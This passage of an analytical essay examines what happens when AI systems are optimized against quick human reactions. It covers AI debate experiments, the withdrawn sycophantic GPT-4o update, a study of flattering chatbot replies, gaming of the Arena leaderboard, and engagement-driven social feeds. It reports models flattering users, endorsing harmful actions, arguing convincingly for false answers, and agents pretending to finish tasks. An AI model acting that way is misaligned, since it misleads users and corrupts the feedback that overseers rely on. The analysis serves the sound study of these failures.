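Suppose optimization raises A from 80% to 85% and B from 30% to 45%. Approval rises from 55% to 65%, while accuracy falls from 75% to 70%. An advocate that always persuaded the judge would reduce accuracy to 50%.

Khan and colleagues found that selection helped consultants more when they argued for a wrong answer. They suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for correct answers and have more room to improve at defending false ones. In a debate, the same selection also strengthens the opponent, who can point out flaws in a false argument. Debaters defending the right answer had an advantage, which grew as the models became more persuasive.

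These trends come from language-model judges. People judged only one level of persuasiveness. They were more accurate with debate than with a single advocate at that level, but the experiment didn't test whether stronger optimization would have made them more accurate. Khan and colleagues also note that debate depends on the checked quotations. Without them, a model could invent a story in which its answer was correct, and a judge who had never read the original couldn't tell. Earlier studies they cite found no benefit for people from one or two rounds of debate on hard reading questions.

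Letting human judges ask the debaters questions did not improve the judges' accuracy either, but their confidence did help identify which verdicts were correct. In debates where judges could not ask questions, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions debated, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. A developer collecting training labels this way could discard the low-confidence ones, although the remaining questions would probably be easier.

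More recent work suggests that people who hear from a single AI advocate are not much harder to persuade of false claims than of true ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined conversations in which language models argued for true or false claims. When people had little confidence in their initial answer, arguments for true and false claims persuaded them equally well. False claims were less successful with people who were already confident of the truth. But people had at least 90% confidence in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

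Language models also gained a smaller advantage than human persuaders did from arguing for the truth. One possible reason is that the models were more persuasive overall, and if so, the advantage of arguing for the truth might shrink further as models improve. Another is that models argue better for positions they already favor. The comparison was between people and models, not more and less optimized versions of one model, so it can't show which explanation is right.

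### What a slower judgment has to add

In the image and shopping experiments, as in Wen and colleagues' study, searching against an automatic stand-in for human judges revealed errors that people also made.

Whether slow judgment would catch those errors depends on whether it adds only time or also new evidence. More time alone is a reliable remedy only when raters already have the evidence they need. A second or two more may be enough to recognize an altered photograph, but a shopper could think about a false product description for an hour and still believe it. The reviewers of research proposals needed someone to run the experiments. In the reading task, judges never saw the story under either procedure, but an opponent who had read it could show them what the other side had left out.

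## Evidence from deployed systems

In experiments, researchers choose the raters, the reward and the amount of training. Companies optimize chatbots and social feeds against users' reactions on a far larger scale, but they rarely publish the details or collect slow judgments. To learn from a deployed system, we need to know what the fast signal was, who made the slow judgments, how strongly the company optimized for the fast signal, and what else could explain the outcome.

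### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. It began restoring the earlier version the next day and finished about 24 hours later.

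OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the episode to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that reinforcement learning for ChatGPT combines several reward signals, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI considers this signal generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

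OpenAI also reports that each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how such changes can still add up to a failure. Suppose a flattering reply loses 1 point on the primary signal and gains 2 points on user feedback. If user feedback makes up a share b of the total weight, flattery changes the reward by

2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1,

which is positive once b exceeds one third. Two changes that each shift 20% of the weight toward user feedback would leave flattery unprofitable if OpenAI made only one of them. Together they would make it pay.

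Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations and its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version, generally looked good. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, choices between two answers, and usage patterns. The test therefore relied partly on the same kind of quick reactions that the new reward had trained the model to get, so a model that had learned to please users would have passed whether or not its advice was good.

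Users reacted well to the model, but some expert testers, who spend much longer with each model, said its behavior "felt" slightly off. Some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks included no test for it. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reaction, and later described this as the wrong call.

OpenAI, not the users who had liked the model, made the slower judgment after two days of monitoring. Nobody has reported asking those users to reread and re-rate their conversations, so some might still have preferred the flattering version. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed how much weight it gave the new signal or how much the model differed from its predecessor.

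Other causes may have contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Surge AI, which sells human-labeled data, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's pursuit of a high Arena ranking was a major cause. OpenAI doesn't mention this in either of its accounts, and Surge AI competes with crowd voting as a source of human judgments. If the report is correct, this cause would still involve fast ratings, because Arena ranks models by crowd votes.

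The episode is strong evidence that a release test based on quick reactions can miss a problem the developer finds unacceptable within days. It is weaker evidence about how much the thumbs data contributed, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and hasn't published a comparison with and without that data.

Afterward, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks, planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates, and said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. In August 2025 it released GPT-5 with further changes meant to reduce sycophancy, but the model remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a benchmark of open-ended requests for advice.

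### How people rate flattering answers

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether individual users rate flattering answers more highly and how those answers affect them, neither of which OpenAI's accounts show. They ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the poster's behavior. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that took one of these two approaches. The table shows the estimated effect of a flattering reply, compared with a disapproving one, on scales from 1 to 7.

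| Experiment | Participants | Rated quality of the reply | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

People gave flattering replies higher ratings and said they were more likely to return to whoever had written them. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received a flattering reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received a disapproving one. A warm tone did not significantly change participants' judgments of the conflict, so the effect came from the endorsement. Participants often called the flattering models "objective" or "fair", and in the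 second experiment flattery had a larger effect on those who saw its source as more objective.

The study by Cheng and colleagues is good evidence that users' ratings can favor replies that make their judgment worse. Optimization can exploit this sort of shared error, but the study didn't optimize a model against these ratings. It also compared flattery only with disapproval, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in ratings may reflect a dislike of criticism, and a tactful reply that presented both sides might have been rated as highly as the flattering one.

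The live chats have another weakness as a test of slow judgment. No outsider judged who was at fault, so some participants who became surer of themselves may have been right. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions immediately after the chats and did not ask participants to rate the replies again once the conflict had played out. In *RLHS*, shoppers did rate a chatbot again after learning how their purchase had turned out.

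Cheng and colleagues also measured how often 11 deployed models endorse what users do. On 2,000 posts from the same forum where the community had judged the writer wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. On a separate set of 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they endorsed the action 47% of the time. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, covers general advice and the forum posts (Stanford, 2026). It appears to be a difference in percentage points, since the human rate for the forum posts was 0%.

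*Science* published an exchange about these comparisons in July 2026. In his letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng accepted that the experiments showed a causal effect but questioned the human baselines. He argued that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not resemble ordinary social life, where people also flatter one another (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

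Cheng and colleagues replied, in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, that no single baseline can be right when people use a chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had compared the models' answers with those of outsiders who had no stake in the conflict, and got similar results with crowdworkers. They left open whether advice from close friends would differ from the models' answers by more or by less.

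Meng's objection affects the claim that chatbots flatter more than people do. It matters little to the question of whether users reward flattery, because the experiments compared two kinds of reply, not models with humans. It is also unclear whether training on ratings caused the high rates of endorsement, because models learn from human writing that contains plenty of reassurance, and Cheng and colleagues did not compare the models before and after preference training.

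### Competing for votes on Arena

Arena, the voting site known in 2025 as LMArena, turns users' quick choices between chatbots into a public ranking. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place. The Decoder (2025) reported that the standard public version ranked 32nd, though score differences between models were often marginal.

The experimental version of Llama 4 gave longer, more engaging answers, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, and users noticed that the public version lacked the same expressive style and emojis. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes, along with the answers being judged. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customized for human preference.

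The published votes are quick judgments, and no panel of careful judges has reported on how both versions of Meta's model answered the same questions. Meta hasn't disclosed how it customized the model, so the amount of optimization is unknown. The gap in rank shows that tuning for voters can greatly improve a model's standing, but voters might have liked the livelier version just as much after thinking longer.

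Arena's adjustments for style give some idea of how much style matters. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, added terms for length, headers, bold text and lists to the pairwise formula that turns votes into scores, much as Miroyan and colleagues later did for citations. Some models then moved substantially in the rankings, including Llama 3.1 405B, which rose to third place on hard questions.

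A later version also controls for emojis and emotional tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports a coefficient of 0.238 for length and 0.029 for headers. Between two equally strong models, the one whose answers are one unit longer on the formula's scale should win about 56% of votes, while an extra unit of headers adds less than one percentage point. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After the adjustment, the experimental Llama 4 and xAI's Grok-3 fell in the ranking, while Anthropic's more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

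These adjustments can't completely separate superficial appeal from quality. Arena notes that positive tone may accompany better answers, so controlling for tone may remove some real quality. Controlling for length can have the same problem, because a complete answer usually takes more words than an incomplete one. The formula can correct only for features that someone has thought to include, so developers could still win votes with false confidence or invented detail.

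### Choosing the best of many variants

Developers can also optimize for Arena by testing many versions of a model and publishing the score of the most popular. This is best-of-n selection applied to whole models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million votes on 243 models and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits its own models to Arena.

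Singh and colleagues simulated how much a developer could gain by testing several variants and picking the highest score. In their summary, ten variants raise the top score by about 100 points, but in their fuller description, 20 variants raise it by about 50. LMArena's operators object in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the result depends on how much the simulated models vary, which they say the researchers chose arbitrarily. The operators estimate the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and say it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

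Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Two different versions of another Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097. LMArena points out that the identical copies' margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. With margins that size, the top scorer among 27 identical models would be overrated by about 20 points on average, so chance alone can matter for a while even if the effect is much smaller than 100 points.

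The dispute concerns the winner's curse, an error that fresh votes correct, but new votes don't remove a preference that most voters share. If one of 27 variants ranks highest because its tone appeals to people in a hurry, the next 2,000 voters will probably like it too. LMArena argues that any sizable gain must come from substantial improvements to the model. That follows only if quick votes measure quality, so it isn't evidence that they do.

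In the study's other experiment, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. On 500 difficult questions taken from Arena, the models beat Llama 3.1 8B 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

LMArena objects that a language model judged the 500 questions, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. The experiment is also weak evidence of a breakdown because scores on the multiple-choice knowledge test hardly changed, and that test is not a slower judgment of the same answers. The models may have become better at the kind of question Arena users ask.

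### Arena in late 2026

Arena still ranks models by votes, but no longer by votes alone. LMArena's policy, last updated in September 2025, limits the leaderboard to generally available models. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena said its policy had always been to publish results only for publicly available models. Yet the experimental Llama 4 had reached second place. In May 2026 the site began correcting for two further biases in some of its votes, one toward the answer on the left and the other toward models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation.

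According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site began ranking models by factual accuracy as well as preference in July. In October it added an Alignment Index that tracks how often AI agents take unauthorized actions, make false attributions or pretend to have finished a task. These additions measure things voters easily miss. But in July Arena also introduced automatic rankings that use reward models trained on millions of its users' votes. A developer who optimized against these rankings could exploit the reward models' errors as well as the voters'.

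Replacing votes with records of behavior creates new proxies. In a ranking of AI agents that Arena launched in June, one score measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, while one that got things right the first time earned no credit. A score for recovering from failed computer commands also gave no credit for flawless work. Arena revised the two scores in September and October.

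### Clicks, regret and recommended posts

Social media companies have optimized for quick reactions on a large scale for longer than chatbot developers have. They measure clicks, likes, replies and viewing time, which may not involve any judgment of quality. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested how well these signals match what users say they want.

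In February 2023, researchers had about 800 Twitter users rate posts the site's algorithm had chosen for them and the most recent posts from accounts they followed. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% contained hostility toward the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% of the political posts in the chronological feed. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall, but not its political ones.

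Unlike the chatbot cases, the study compares an optimized feed with a natural alternative for the same people. Overall, the algorithm did find posts that users liked a little more, which fits the idea that early gains can be real. However, answering a survey question about a tweet takes seconds, so the study compares two fast signals. It shows that clicks and stated preferences can favor different posts, but it doesn't show what users would have concluded after a week.

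Milli and colleagues found that ranking posts by stated preferences would reduce angry and hostile content but might show people more posts from their own political side.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan offer a theory of how engagement diverges from value. They model a user with an impulsive and a reflective side, and a platform that observes only what the user does. Even if the platform's operators sincerely want to serve users, they can go wrong, because a long visit may mean either that the content is valuable or that it is hard to stop using.

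A simplified version of their model shows the effect. After each post, the user continues on impulse with probability p, and otherwise leaves. A post is worth v to the reflective side until the user has had enough, and after each post there is a probability q that the user hasn't yet. Every post also costs W in time. The average visit lasts 1/(1 − p) posts, and its value is

v / (1 − pq) − W / (1 − p).

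The table uses v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Chance of continuing on impulse (p) | Average number of posts | Value on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.7 |
| 0.95 | 20 | −7.5 |

A little impulsiveness helps, because it keeps the user reading posts that are still worthwhile. The value to the user peaks when visits last nearly four posts and falls as they get longer. Once p exceeds about 0.91, a user who anticipates this would do better not to open the app. A platform that maximizes viewing time would therefore stop just short of that point, where visits last about 11 posts and are worth almost nothing to the user.

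This decline differs from the one in the lecture example, where fast raters mistook bad work for good. Here the user may know that the next post isn't worth reading and read it anyway. Asking users later whether they were glad they had spent the time might fix that, but giving them more information about the posts wouldn't.

### Feedback from users and from paid annotators

Most of this evidence concerns users, while much of RLHF relies on paid annotators. Only a small and possibly unusual minority of users give any feedback. They judge answers about their own lives, without instructions, and often have a stake in being told they are right. Annotators usually judge other people's conversations, and developers can give them guidelines, test them and drop those who perform badly.

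Annotators may therefore be less susceptible to flattery, and they are harder to target individually than the simulated users in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. But users often know things annotators don't, such as whether the code ran or the advice suited their circumstances. An annotator working through a queue may be more easily impressed by an invented statistic than a user who has to act on it.

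Cheng and colleagues found that participants who only imagined being in a conflict preferred flattering replies by a larger margin than those who discussed their own conflicts. Imagining the conflict is somewhat closer to an annotator's position. The results therefore don't show that a personal stake makes people reward flattery more, but they don't rule it out either, because the replies and the length of the conversations also differed between the two groups.

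The GPT-4o episode is also inconclusive. OpenAI's primary reward signal had restrained sycophancy until user feedback weakened its influence. This would be evidence in favor of instructed raters if the signal came from them, but OpenAI doesn't say where it came from.

### Why cases give neither a rate nor a curve

It is hard to learn from deployed systems how often optimization against fast raters goes wrong, because a company investigates and explains an update mainly when something has visibly failed. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and explained the withdrawal of one for sycophancy. This doesn't establish a failure rate of one in five, because the updates used different mixtures of rewards, and a slower drift toward flattery might not have caused enough complaints for anyone to reverse it. Updates in which user feedback simply improved the model would attract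 no attention.

The cases also provide little evidence about other levels of optimization. OpenAI has described one version before the thumbs data and one after, and Arena ranked one tuned and one standard version of Llama 4. With half as much weight on user feedback, the GPT-4o update might have been an improvement, or it might have failed in the same way but more mildly, without anyone noticing. Meta's experiments with heart reactions come closer to showing how behavior changes with the level of optimization, because the repeated "Sending Love" farewells appeared under heavier optimization. But the researchers tried only a few settings and did not ask users for a slower judgment of the replies they had liked.
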